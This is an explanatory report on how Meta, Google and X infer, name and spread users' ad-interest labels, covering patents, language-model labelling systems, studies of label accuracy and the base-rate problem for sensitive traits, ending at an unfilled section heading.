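The method in Arnoux and Powell's patent probably doesn't create Facebook's ad-interest categories, at least not in the form described. An advertiser submits a target group, and the software divides it into subgroups for that advertiser. The patent doesn't describe adding these subgroups to the list of interest categories that other advertisers can choose.

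The patent's descriptions also differ from the interest categories that researchers have recorded, because they string several topics together, while a category such as "Milk" names only one. The patent's vocabulary of about 6,000 topics is far smaller than the 126,000 labels that González Cabañas and colleagues found. A slur that a few hundred people had typed into their profiles would be unlikely to be among the 6,000 most visited topics, so this method is a poor explanation for the antisemitic categories of 2017.

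It is unclear whether Facebook ever used the method. The patent's legal claims mention neither LDA nor k-means, so Facebook could also have built a system that uses different statistics and still falls under the claims.

Audience Insights is the closest known product, since it described an audience by the pages its members liked. According to Social Media Examiner, the tool had six tabs: demographics, page likes, location, activity, household and purchases. None covered subgroups, and the tool seems to have compared the chosen audience with everyone else on Facebook without dividing that audience into groups.

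There is better evidence that Meta can group users who engage with the same things. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's researchers built a set of artificial users for testing language models. They used an existing model of interests to find people who had engaged with the same 10 interest clusters, and formed 1,000 groups of at least 10 people each. They then mixed the activity of each group's members to hide their identities. This was a research project on short videos, and the groups had no names.

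### Language models that name interests and groups

A string of topics makes a clumsy description. A language model can turn the same information into a more natural description, and several teams published systems that do this in 2025 and 2026.

Meta uses a language model to name the interests of individual users. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends content on Instagram and Facebook, parts of which have been running for more than a year. The model generates possible interests, in ordinary words, from a selection of a user's recent activity. Other software then searches the user's history for events that support each interest, partly by using co-engagement, and drops any interest with fewer than three supporting events. Raising this threshold from zero to three increased the share of interests that matched a reference list from 69.9% to 77.4%,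 but reduced the share of the list that the system found from 46.2% to 28.7%. When 393 users reviewed the interests on display, they rated about 88.5% as accurate.

The system also checks once whether each phrase is sensitive and reuses the result for every user, which saves a great deal of computing. But a check on the words alone can't detect a proxy, a category with a neutral name whose members mostly share a sensitive trait. "Low-sugar recipes" would probably pass, even if most of the people with that label had diabetes.

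*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google combines clustering with a language model on a video platform with billions of users. The software sorts the videos that one person has watched into clusters, then gives the language model a few titles from each cluster so that it can name the cluster. Sorting the videos first leads to more specific names. From an unsorted list of titles, the model produced "bengali tv shows", but when it received the titles in clusters, it named individual series.

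Google also surveyed thousands of American users about these names. More than 80% said the name summarised the videos very or extremely closely. In a second survey, 57% preferred the model's names to topics from a database of entities, and another 20% rated the two as equal. If advertisers have similar tastes, platforms may have a commercial reason to replace entity names with model-written ones. Google runs a safety classifier on the model's answers. If the classifier flags an answer as unsafe or sensitive, the system keeps the user's previous set of names.

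Both of these systems name the interests of one person at a time. *ProfiLLM* (2026) instead sorts people into groups, in this case the users of a ride-hailing service. A language model devised the sorting rules, which produced groups such as "Night Owls" and "Long-Distance Drivers". The groups are probably less clearly separated than they look in the paper's chart, because the researchers removed the 20% of users furthest from the centre of each group before drawing it.

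*Can We Unmask the Underground?* (2026) studies users of underground forums linked to cybercrime. For each cluster, a language model read the posts of 20 randomly chosen members and suggested a theme. The researchers repeated this five times per cluster to see if the themes agreed, and one person checked whether they fitted the posts. A sample of 20 can easily miss a minority. If 5% of a group share a trait, there is about a 36% chance that nobody in the sample has it.

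Language models may also put sensitive traits into words. In *LangLasso* (2026), a model given household data described one cluster as non-parents with higher incomes (75,000 compared with 45,000). A model given "Insulin pumps" and "Low-sugar recipes" would probably write something like "People managing diabetes". Under the patent's method, the advertiser has to make that guess. If a model made it, a simple filter could catch the word "diabetes". But if the filter failed, the label would state as fact something that might be untrue of Ben and Cara.

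Models can also make mistakes about what users did. Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested 11 language models available in early 2026 and found that they had difficulty counting likes, skips and other actions. Newer models may do better. *Learning Multi-Order Block Structure in Higher-Order Networks* (2025), which used a language model to label groups of students and scientific papers, warns that labels from such models are "probabilistic summaries derived from their training data". A model may therefore describe what such groups are usually like, rather than what the data show about this one.

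None of these papers describes a platform that sells advertisers access to groups of users named by a language model. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) comes closest, but its groups don't need names. The software uses k-means to sort users into groups and predicts which groups suit a new ad. It then gives the centroid of each suitable group to a language model, which writes a version of the ad's title to appeal to that group. The centroid is a list of numbers, so an employee looking for sensitive labels would have no text to check.

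## How does an interest label spread to people who never stated it?

Software can spread an interest label by finding users who resemble the people already associated with it. Someone who has never liked a watchmaker's page may see ads for watches because they have other things in common with people who click on such ads. Facebook applied for patents on several ways to do this from 2014 onwards. These methods help explain why a person gets a label but not where the label came from, because none of them creates category names.

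### Copying a topic to similar users

Cheng, Hong and Ye (2016), in *Clustering users of a social networking system based on user interactions*, describe a program that takes an existing topic and stores it on new users. Facebook applied for this patent in May 2015. A topic is the subject of an ad or a post, such as "coffee", "skating" or "hunting", and advertisers can target it. The program works like this:

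1. It collects the ads whose advertisers targeted a topic, such as "coffee".
2. It searches a log of past actions for users who saw one of these ads and responded, for instance by clicking on it, liking it or sharing it. It can limit the search to a recent period.
3. It looks for other users who resemble the people who responded. The simplest test is whether a user shares a minimum number or percentage of characteristics with one of them. Alternatively, the program can train a statistical model on the people who responded and apply it to everyone else.
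4. It gives each similar user a score, which may measure how close the resemblance is or how likely the user is to respond to the same ads.
5. It ranks these users and selects the highest, or selects everyone above a minimum score.
6. It stores the topic on the selected users. Advertisers who target "coffee" can now reach them.

Suppose Farid clicks on an ad for a coffee grinder. Facebook has five details about him: he is in his thirties, lives in Leeds, likes a bakery and a cycling magazine, and belongs to a film club. Gita shares four of the five, or 80%. If the threshold is 70%, the program adds her to the group, even though none of the shared details is about coffee and she may not drink it.

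Cheng and colleagues intended the method to extend a topic's ads to "users who have not explicitly associated themselves with the topic". In one version, the program selects only users who have fewer than a set number of topics. That makes commercial sense because Facebook has fewer targeted ads to show these users, but they may also be the people it knows least about.

The program starts with a named topic and gathers people around it. Despite the patent's title, this differs from ordinary clustering methods such as k-means, which divide all users into unnamed groups. The antisemitic employer entries of 2017 probably did not spread this way, since an employer is not the subject of an ad. A disease label could spread this way, because a disease can be the subject of an ad and Cheng and colleagues describe no exception for sensitive topics.

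Facebook changed the patent's main legal claim before the US patent office granted the patent in June 2020. In the application, the claim ended with storing the topic for the selected users. In the granted version (Cheng, Hong and Ye, 2020), it ends with showing those users another ad on the topic, and it also requires a machine learning model. Applicants often narrow a claim to satisfy an examiner, so the change is weak evidence about what Facebook built. The granted patent's summary still describes linking the selected users to the topic.

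### How the group could keep growing

The design could easily produce a feedback loop. Once the program has stored "coffee" on Gita, she will see coffee ads. If she clicks on one, she becomes an example of a person who responds to them, and the next time the program runs, it can look for people who resemble her. Cheng and colleagues do not describe this loop, which is an inference from the design. It would occur unless the program ignored clicks from users it had labelled itself.

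The group's growth depends on the share of new members who click and how many similar users the program adds for each click. Suppose 10,000 people have the topic, 1% of them click, and the program adds 50 users per click. The 100 clicks bring in 5,000 new people. If 1% of each new group clicks, the next rounds add 2,500, then 1,250, and so on, each half the size of the last because 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The additions total 5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10,000, which doubles the group.

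If the program added 100 users per click instead, each round would be as large as the one before, and the group would keep growing until the program ran out of similar people. This assumes the program uses each click only once and never picks the same person twice, so real growth would probably be slower. People who don't care about coffee should also click less often, which would shrink each round.

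Capping the group's size would stop its growth, but its membership could still change over time. If several coffee ads show cyclists, more cyclists may click, and the program will look for people who resemble them. If it counts only recent clicks, the original coffee drinkers stop serving as examples. After enough rounds, the "coffee" group might consist mostly of cyclists who click on ads.

It would be hard to tell from clicks alone whether people labelled as interested in coffee click on coffee ads more often than other users would. People without the label rarely see those ads, so Facebook has little evidence of how often they would click. It could find out by showing some coffee ads to randomly chosen users.

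### Widening the audience when an ad slot opens

Facebook's software can also widen an audience without recording a new interest for anyone. *Runtime expansion of targeting criteria based on user characteristics* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that runs when a user opens Facebook and there is space for an ad. The program checks whether the user matches the audience an advertiser asked for. If not, it checks whether the user is similar enough to count anyway.

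One example is a man in Minnesota who likes hockey, potlucks (meals where each guest brings a dish) and lutefisk (a Scandinavian dish of dried fish soaked in lye). He matches an ad for men who like hockey. He has shown no interest in buffets, but living in Minnesota and liking potlucks both predict that interest, so he can also see ads aimed at people who like buffets. He might also see ads aimed at fans of the Minnesota Wild, the local professional hockey team, although he has no connection to the team's page.

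The program can calculate the score as a weighted sum. If living in Minnesota adds 0.3 to the buffet score, potlucks add 0.5 and hockey adds 0.1, the man gets 0.9. He counts as a match if the cut-off is 0.9 or lower. To set the cut-off, the program scores a sample of users and picks a value higher than, say, 95% of their scores. Facebook or the advertiser can change the percentage.

This kind of cut-off fixes the size of the group regardless of how many people have the interest. If only 1% of users like buffets, at least four-fifths of the top-scoring 5% do not, however good the scoring is. A stricter cut-off would reduce these errors, but the advertiser would reach fewer people.

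Cheng and colleagues cite this patent as an example of how to score users, and Sue Ann Hong is an inventor on both. Boris Arnoux, who helped invent the method for describing groups by their page likes, also worked on this patent and on *Expansion Of Targeting Criteria Based On Advertisement Performance* (Wu, Arnoux and colleagues, 2016), a patent application for software that monitors how an ad performs against its goal and can widen the targeting. Several related applications by overlapping teams suggest sustained work on the problem, which makes it more likely that Facebook used some version of the idea. Meta's current expansion beyond an advertiser's chosen interests has much the same effect, though the company may have built it quite differently.

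### Lookalike audiences

Advertisers can also supply the starting group. Meta's developer pages, *Ads and Commerce*, list several ways to build this group, called a custom audience. An advertiser can upload customers' details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, or select people who have engaged with its page, used its app or visited its website. Meta's software can then look for other users who resemble these people to create a lookalike audience.

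The advertiser sets the size of a lookalike audience as a percentage of the people in a chosen country. A 1% audience contains the closest matches, and a larger percentage adds people who are less similar. Jon Loomer, who trains advertisers to use Meta's tools, explains that a setting called Advantage lookalike lets Meta raise the percentage if it expects better results. The software still uses the original custom audience as its examples.

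This makes a feedback loop less likely than in the method described by Cheng and colleagues, because a new person who clicks on the ad does not automatically become an example. A loop can still form if the custom audience consists of visitors to the advertiser's website and updates automatically, since people who click on the ad usually become visitors.

A lookalike audience doesn't need a topic name. If an advertiser's customers have diabetes, the audience might consist mostly of people with diabetes, but their ad preferences would not necessarily show this. The audience can also reproduce any other skew in the customer list, such as a shortage of women.

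### Embeddings learned from pages

Comparing users by shared characteristics works badly when they have few exact matches. If one person likes a watchmaker and another likes a jeweller, a simple count of shared likes includes neither. Software can instead learn an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each page or user. Pages that similar people engage with have similar numbers.

*Systems and methods for recommending pages* (Green and Brewer, 2020) describes how to learn embeddings for pages. The software records each time a user visits, likes or posts on a page, and puts these interactions in order. It splits the list into sessions wherever there is an unusually long gap, and discards sessions that contain only one page or are abnormally long.

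It then treats each session as a sentence and each page as a word. This allows it to use skip-gram, a method developed for learning the meanings of words from the words around them. The software looks at a few neighbouring pages at a time, typically three to five, and picks pairs. For each pair, it adjusts the numbers to raise this probability:

P(page B | page A) = e^(A·B) ÷ the sum of e^(A·X) over all pages X

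Here, A·B is the dot product of the two pages' numbers, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a watchmaker's page has the numbers (1, 0), a pen maker's has (0.8, 0.2) and a fishing shop's has (0, 1). The watchmaker's dot product is 0.8 with the pen maker and 0 with the fishing shop. If we leave out the watchmaker's own page, the probability for the pen maker is 2.23 ÷ (2.23 + 1), or 69%. If people often connect to the watchmaker and the pen maker in the same session, the software might change the pen maker's numbers to (1.2, 0.1), which raises the probability to 77%.

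After many such adjustments, two pages can end up close together even if nobody has connected to both in one session. A watchmaker and a jeweller may each appear in sessions with the same tailor, which pulls both towards the tailor and so towards each other. Lift would miss this similarity because it counts only direct overlaps between two pages.

Small pages are difficult to place because they appear in few sessions. Green and Brewer give the example of a local coffee brand, which attracts far fewer people than a national one. Their software therefore makes up extra sessions by moving at random between connected pages. If 40% of the people who visit one page go on to another, the software takes that route 40% of the time. In one version, it creates 16 artificial sessions starting from each page, each eight pages long. It can also learn the numbers for large pages first and keep them fixed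 while it places the small ones around them.

Green and Brewer's system is meant to recommend pages, and they do not describe using it to add ad labels to users. However, its recommendations could spread labels indirectly. If Facebook suggests a watchmaker's page to someone because they like a pen maker, and they then like the watchmaker's page, Facebook has a reason to add "Watches" to their interests. The company continued to work on page recommendations and in April 2022 received another patent with the same title, *Systems and methods for recommending pages* (Green, Vusirikala and colleagues, 2022).

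### Groups that have numbers but no names

Users can have embeddings as well. In *User clustering in a latent space for identifying user interest*, Zhang and Yang (2020) build them from the words in the posts and ads that a person has engaged with. Words already have embeddings, learned from a large body of text, that place "buy" close to "purchase" and far from "alligator". The software averages the embeddings of the keywords to get one for the user, and can give extra weight to some words, such as those in a title.

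It then divides all users into 256 clusters and gives each cluster the average of its members' numbers. It can divide each of these into 256 smaller clusters, and so on. Three levels would give about 16.8 million clusters, averaging roughly 120 people each on a service with two billion users. Each cluster is identified by its number at every level, such as (125, 72, 153).

When an advertiser submits an ad, the software averages the embeddings of the ad's keywords and finds the cluster whose numbers are closest to that average. If that cluster contains too few people, the software adds another whose identifier differs in as few positions as possible. For (125, 72, 153), that could be (125, 72, 40), which differs only in the last position.

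Zhang and Yang contrast their method with conventional systems, in which an advertiser chooses characteristics such as "specific named interests". Under their method, an ad for insulin pumps could reach people who read about blood sugar even if "diabetes" had never been a listed category. Nobody could find such a group by searching Ads Manager for offensive or medical names. An employee who wanted to know what the members of cluster (125, 72, 153) had in common would have to look at what they had read.

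The US patent office granted these four patents to Facebook, Inc., which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Each patent gives the company the right to stop others from using a method, but that right lapses early if the company stops paying renewal fees.

| Patent | Source | Filed | Granted | Use of named interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,509,816 | Hong and colleagues | May 2014 | December 2019 | Counts similar users as a match for an ad's criteria |
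| 10,672,029 | Cheng and colleagues | May 2015 | June 2020 | Stores an existing topic on similar users |
| 10,579,941 | Green and Brewer | September 2016 | March 2020 | None; recommends pages |
| 10,740,825 | Zhang and Yang | April 2018 | August 2020 | None; matches an ad's words to numbered clusters |

### SimClusters at Twitter

There is much better evidence about a similar system at Twitter, now called X, because the company published both a research paper and the source code. Twitter's engineers presented SimClusters in 2020. It finds communities among the accounts that people follow, and X's *Communities Recommendations*, an undated help page, explains the steps:

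1. The software compares accounts by their followers, using cosine similarity. If one account has 100 followers, another has 400, and 50 people follow both, the similarity is 50 ÷ √(100 × 400) = 0.25.
2. It links similar accounts and removes the weakest links.
3. It searches the remaining network for communities and assigns each account to one at most. An engineer chooses the number of communities in advance.
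4. It works out every user's interests from the accounts they follow. Someone who follows three accounts in one community and one in another gets a 3 and a 1, before the software removes weak results.
5. It gives each new post a blank list of numbers. Whenever someone likes the post, the software adds that person's interests to the list.

The software sorted the 20 million most-followed accounts into about 145,000 communities, an average of around 138 accounts each. Following a few of a community's accounts is enough for a user to count as interested in it, even if they have never said anything about its subject. A post also gains an audience from the people who like it, whatever words it contains.

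The communities are numbered, but one program in the code connects them to names. It lists the communities for each entity in the company's database and the entities for each community. An engineer could use the second list to match a numbered community with, say, a football club or a political party. Facebook's software could have attached names from its entity graph to clusters in the same way, although none of its four patents describes this. X uses the communities to recommend posts and user-run discussion groups, and the help page does not mention selling them to advertisers.

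Twitter soon developed embeddings that use more than who follows whom. El-Kishky and colleagues (2022) argued that embeddings built from one kind of action may not suit other tasks, and described TwHIN, which learns from several kinds at once.

X has since moved its main feed to a different system. The company published the new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The May 2026 version of its notes (X, 2026) describes a model called Phoenix, adapted from the Grok language model. Phoenix turns a user's history of likes, replies and shares into one embedding and each post into another, then finds the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. It also predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, including liking a post and blocking its author.

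The notes list no SimClusters component. The help page still describes SimClusters in the present tense, so X may use it to recommend discussion groups, or may not have updated the page. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported that X released code again in August 2026, including its filters for problematic content. By October, X was developing models to predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

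X's software still collects the topics a user follows before it chooses posts, although X's engineers say they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the feed. Learned embeddings and named topics can therefore exist in the same system.

### Named interests in Meta's current system

Meta's advertising still uses named interests, but its software no longer depends on them to find an audience. Software could learn an embedding for each user from Meta's current graph of users and ads entities, much as TwHIN did at Twitter. According to Jon Loomer, when Advantage+ audience is on, Meta looks for an audience using evidence such as past sales and activity that its tracking code records on the advertiser's website, none of which requires a label such as "Watches".

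Advertisers can still choose their audience by named categories. Meta's developer page *Basic Targeting*, which includes changes from May 2026, has a sample ad for people who work in "Accounting and finance" and have "Recently Moved". These are an industry and a life event, so they are weaker evidence about inferred interests. But the interests that Meta merged in 2025 still have names, and Meta would have had little reason to reorganise them if it had stopped using them.

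Meta's software also uses topics to choose ordinary posts. Meta's page *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes using topics that a user seems interested in, based on the groups they engage with. To predict whether someone will like a post, the software uses the number of posts on a topic that they have liked in the last 30 days. The page covers the feed, not ads, but Meta's ad software could use topics in the same way, as one input among many. A user's topics would then affect which ads they saw even if the advertiser had chosen no interests.

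## Which actions earn a user an interest label, and how often is it wrong?

Facebook can give a user an interest label for liking a page, clicking on an ad or commenting on a post. In a 2022 experiment, scrolling through a page was enough. Users in the same study rejected about three in ten of their labels. Labels for rare groups, which include many sensitive ones, could be wrong far more often. Most of the evidence comes from 2017 to 2022, before Meta merged many of its interests, so it describes an older version of the system.

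### From page likes to scrolling

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), created a fake Facebook account, liked 7 pages about US politics and 15 about television shows, and did nothing else. Facebook gave the account 27 interests and attributed each to a page like, so at least one like must have produced more than one label.

Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das tested a wider range of actions in *Analyzing the Impact and Accuracy of Facebook Activity on Facebook's Ad-Interest Inference Process* (2022). They created 14 new accounts and controlled the demographic details and behaviour of each one, according to *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*, a press release from their university, NC State. They carried out planned actions, such as liking a page or commenting on a post, and tracked the interests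 that Facebook added. New accounts start with no interests, so the researchers could trace labels back to their own actions.

Sabir called Facebook's approach to inferring interests "aggressive" because viewing or scrolling through a page could produce a label without a like or a click. None of the six stock explanations that González Cabañas and colleagues recorded in 2018 specifically mentioned viewing or scrolling. The closest referred generally to "what you do on Facebook" and gave page likes and ad clicks as examples.

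The software also seemed to ignore whether users liked a subject. Social Media Today's *So how accurate are Facebook’s ad targeting options anyway?* quotes an example where the researchers left a negative comment on a Harry Potter page. The account received the interests "Harry Potter" and "Daniel Radcliffe", the lead actor in the films. A person who complains about a political party or a religious sect could presumably get an interest label for it too.

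In another case, the researchers visited the page of Apple, the technology company, and Facebook inferred an interest in apples, the fruit. This mistake is different because the software detected a real visit but chose the wrong entity. It is surprising because the page should have made clear which Apple the visitor meant. Perhaps the software reduced the page to a word and then looked up that word.

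A similar mistake may have affected many more people. Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, collected the Facebook interests of 208 people in Pakistan and the United States. The ten most frequent were mostly broad subjects, such as "Food", "Music" and "Technology", but also included "Entre Rios Province", in Argentina. It is unlikely that so many of these people cared about the province, and a faulty match between a word and an entity would explain the label.

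Facebook can also learn from activity on other websites. Many businesses install the Facebook pixel, code that reports what Facebook users do on their sites. To see how much of a Facebook profile browsing might explain, Bashir and colleagues collected up to 100 days of each participant's browsing history and checked which websites contained Facebook's trackers. They then sorted the websites and the interests into the same 465 subjects. For the median participant, recent browsing could account for less than 9% of the subjects in the profile.

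That figure is probably too low, because the history came only from a desktop browser and Facebook may have inferred many of the interests years earlier. But people who said they spent more time reading and posting on social media tended to have more Facebook interests, which suggests that activity on Facebook was the main source.

### What 14 accounts can show

One account is enough to prove that scrolling can produce a label, provided that the researchers did nothing else that might explain it, and fourteen accounts make a fluke less likely. But they can't show how often scrolling has this effect on ordinary users, whose accounts may contain ten years of likes. The software may rely on weak evidence when it has little else to use, as with a new account.

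Sabir and colleagues judged 33.22% of the interests on their test accounts to be inaccurate or irrelevant. This figure depends heavily on which actions they chose. Posting negative comments more often would probably have produced more wrong labels, and only liking pages might have produced fewer. A sample of 14 accounts is also too small to justify reporting the figure to two decimal places.

The accounts did not belong to real people, so there was no owner who could confirm whether a label was accurate. MediaPost's *Facebook Interest Category Targeting Up To 33% Inaccurate, Research Finds* reports that the researchers instead compared the interests with the activities they had planned. This is a reasonable test of whether a label fits the action that produced it, but it can't detect when someone visits a page out of curiosity or by accident.

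The timing may also matter, because Sabir and colleagues did most of their work after April 2021, when Apple began making iPhone apps ask for permission to track users. Social Media Today suggests that Facebook may have responded by relying more on what people did inside its own app. There is no earlier run of the experiment to compare with, so this remains a guess.

### How many labels users reject

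Sabir and colleagues also recruited 146 people from the United States, Europe and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. A browser extension collected the interest labels from their accounts, and participants said that 29.3% of the labels did not interest them.

This is close to the 33.22% from the test accounts, but the two figures measure different things, so the agreement may be partly luck. Search Engine Land's *Facebook ads ‘Interest Categories’ may be up to 33% inaccurate* objects that all the participants came from one recruitment website and that it is unclear what counted as an interest. The second objection seems more serious, because almost anyone would accept "Food" or "Music", and a profile full of such labels could look accurate without telling an advertiser much.

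Bashir and colleagues used a stricter measure and found much lower accuracy. They studied 82 students in Pakistan and 138 people in the United States, and compared Facebook with Google and two data brokers, Oracle BlueKai and Nielsen eXelate. Each participant rated 20 interests, chosen at random from their Facebook, Google and eXelate profiles, on a five-point scale. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the interests they rated.

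The result depends heavily on which ratings count as relevant. If only the top two count, between 86% and 91% of participants rated fewer than half of their interests relevant. Including the middle rating reduces this to between 52% and 56%. An advertiser selling expensive cameras might want the stricter standard, while mild interest could be enough for one selling soft drinks.

No company's labels were more relevant than the others', but Facebook's average profile contained 524 interests, compared with 42 at Google and 9 at eXelate. If 29% of those 524 are wrong, the average Facebook user has about 150 wrong labels.

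Bashir and colleagues suspected that Facebook let its profiles grow indefinitely while Google and eXelate removed old interests. Andreou and colleagues checked the ad preferences of 35 users every day for five months and found that 10.7 labels changed on an average day. That count combines additions and removals, so it doesn't show whether the profiles were growing.

The most representative sample came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which surveyed 963 adult Facebook users in the United States (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019, *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*). Of these, 59% said their list of categories was very or somewhat accurate, and 27% said it was not very or not at all accurate. Most of the rest had no list to judge.

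But Pew asked about the list as a whole. Someone with 30 categories, 10 of them wrong, could fairly call it "somewhat accurate", so the 27% is a share of people and can't be compared directly with the share of labels that Sabir's participants rejected. Pew's respondents probably also saw a different list, the section of the ad preferences page for demographic and behavioural categories, which Andreou and colleagues describe as separate from the much longer list of interests. More than half of Pew's respondents had 20 categories or fewer, and those without any saw the message "You have no behaviors".

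Pew's questions about particular labels are more useful for judging sensitive categories. About half of respondents had a political label, and 73% of those said it was accurate. Among those with a label, 36% of self-described moderates disagreed with it, compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals. One possible reason is that moderates may follow politicians and news outlets from both sides.

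About a fifth had a "multicultural affinity", which Facebook assigned to people whose activity "aligns with" African American, Hispanic or Asian American culture. Facebook had no such label for white culture. Of the people with an affinity label, 60% said they felt a fairly strong affinity for the group. While 57% said they belonged to it, 39% said they did not, so an advertiser who treated the label as a record of ethnicity would often have been wrong.

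All these studies asked people only about labels they had, so they missed interests that Facebook had not detected. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020) compared inferred interests in music with answers to a survey. Facebook had linked 81% of respondents to rock, and it assigned rock, electronic music and hip-hop more often than respondents chose them. Respondents chose world music much more often than Facebook assigned it. Facebook's labels may therefore exaggerate popular tastes and miss less common ones.

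### What Facebook told users about their labels

Andreou and colleagues collected 9,929 of the short explanations that Facebook gave for its interest labels. Nearly all mentioned a page like, an ad click or general Facebook activity, with page likes and ad clicks roughly equally common. About 97% were too vague for a user to identify the action that led to the label. For example, a user might learn that "Electronic music" came from liking a related page, but not which page, so they would not know what to unlike.

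The ad preferences were also incomplete. The researchers checked them daily and found 205 attributes, spread over 24 users, that Facebook had mentioned when explaining an ad but that they never saw in that user's preferences. Some may have appeared for less than a day, between checks. The researchers also bought ads aimed at attributes missing from the users' lists, and some of the ads reached them. Facebook left out everything it had obtained from data brokers. A company representative had said this was deliberate, because Facebook had not collected the data itself.

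Facebook separately explained why a user was seeing a particular ad. The researchers ran 79 campaigns that each required two or three attributes, and Facebook never showed more than one of them in its explanation. When the attributes were of the same type, it always showed the most common one. An advertiser could therefore combine a rare, sensitive interest with "Video games", which 915 million users had, and people who received the ad would probably see only "Video games".

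Sabir and colleagues, who knew what their test accounts had done, also found Facebook's explanations too general and sometimes misleading. Many users were in no position to complain, because they had never seen their list of traits and interests. In Pew's survey, 74% of respondents did not know that the list existed, and MediaPost reports that 65.8% of Sabir's participants had never visited theirs. After the Pew survey, a Facebook spokesperson said that the company wanted people to understand its ad settings, according to Next TV's *Survey*.

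Correcting the list may not have helped much. In the study by Bashir and colleagues, 17% of the American participants said they had edited their Google and Facebook interests, but they found their labels no more relevant than the Pakistani students did, none of whom had edited theirs. Those who edited their interests may have changed very little, or the companies may have added new wrong labels afterwards.

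### Why a label for a rare group is usually wrong

A program that performs equally well on two traits can still produce far more wrong labels for the rarer one. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 users have a certain illness, and the program correctly labels 80% of them but wrongly labels 5% of everyone else.

The program labels 8,000 of the people who have the illness. It also labels 5% of the 990,000 who don't have it, which is 49,500 people, so only about 14% of the 57,500 users with the label have the illness. This is called the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common the trait is.

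In general, if p is the share of users with the trait, s is the share of them that the program finds, and f is the share of other users that it wrongly labels:

P(trait | label) = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The next table keeps s at 80% and f at 5%, and changes only how common the trait is.

| Users with the trait, out of 1,000,000 | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are correct |
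|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 25,000 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

A company could truthfully describe the program in the third row as 95% accurate. It correctly labels 8,000 people and correctly leaves 940,500 healthy people unlabelled, a total of 948,500 out of 1,000,000. Most of that accuracy comes from not labelling people who don't have the illness.

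For half of the labels in the third row to be correct, the program could wrongly label only about 0.8% of healthy users. For a trait shared by one person in 1,000, the limit would be 0.08%. Such low error rates are hard to achieve if scrolling through a page can trigger a label. Many healthy people might visit a charity's page after a news story about a disease, and most of them would have no lasting interest in the subject.

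One remedy is to require two signs before assigning a label. Suppose the signs are independent and each has the same error rates as before. The program would then correctly label 64% of the people with the illness and wrongly label only 0.25% of the others. That gives 6,400 correct labels and 2,475 wrong ones, so 72% are correct, but the program misses 3,600 people with the illness instead of 2,000. In practice the improvement would often be smaller because the signs are related. For example, someone who scrolls through a page is also more likely to comment on it.

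The error rates in this example are invented, and Facebook has not published its own. But an average of about 30% wrong labels is a poor guide to how often sensitive labels are wrong, because researchers who sample labels at random will mostly get ordinary ones, such as "Food", and could easily miss a rare label that is wrong nine times out of ten.

A label that is usually wrong about people's health can still be valuable to an advertiser. Even with 86% of the labels wrong, the labelled group contains 14 times the usual share of people with the illness.

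### Newer tests with fake accounts

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the label-accuracy test in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use fake accounts, but they mostly study the posts and ads these accounts receive.

In *You See It, They Don't* (2026), researchers created four Instagram accounts with empty biographies and meaningless usernames. They used each account to follow either Democratic or Republican politicians, without liking, sharing or commenting on anything. Instagram soon showed each account mostly posts matching the party of the politicians it followed. Following a few politicians was evidently enough to change the feed, though this doesn't show whether Meta also gave the accounts a political label.

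*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes a similar test of TikTok in December 2025. Automated accounts spent a day searching for terms related to an assigned interest, such as beauty, then watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Because they did all three for each matching video, the test can't separate the effects of these actions, which Sabir and colleagues tried to do.

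Other researchers have turned to ad delivery. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines how a system that Meta introduced after a legal settlement with the US Department of Justice affects who sees ads for opportunities and what those ads cost. This shift makes sense if advertisers now leave more of the targeting to Meta's software, because a wrong label matters less when the software doesn't have to use it.

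### Conversations with Meta's AI

On 16 December 2025, Meta also began using conversations with its AI features to personalise posts and ads in most regions. Meta gives the example of a user who talks to its assistant about hiking. It may infer that this person is interested in hiking, just as if they had liked a page about it, and show them hiking groups or ads for boots.

The change covers both voice and text conversations with the assistant, which is part of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the company's Ray-Ban Display glasses (Roytburg, 2025). Meta says more than a billion people use it every month. Conversations on WhatsApp affect a person's other accounts only if the person has linked WhatsApp to those accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

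A conversation could be better evidence than a like, because people often explain what they want and why. Software could use those details to distinguish someone planning a hike from someone who hates hiking and wants to get out of a trip. Meta has not explained whether its software makes such distinctions, or whether a conversation can add a named interest to the user's ad preferences.

Meta promises not to show people ads based on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, though outsiders would find this hard to check. The promise mentions only ads, but the new policy also covers recommended posts and groups. If the assistant's user joined a diabetes support group that was suggested to them, that would be a new action on Facebook, separate from the conversation.

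To keep the promise, Meta needs software that can detect sensitive conversations. If 10 million people each had one conversation about their health with the assistant in a month, and the software detected 95% of those conversations, it would miss 500,000. Borderline cases, such as a request for low-sugar recipes, are even harder to detect.

Users may not have noticed the change. Meta said it would notify people from 7 October 2025 through its apps and by email. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that the email covered the change very briefly and that most users do not read company blogs. It called for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to oversee a full assessment of the privacy and security risks.

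## Why did hateful and sensitive categories appear that nobody had chosen?

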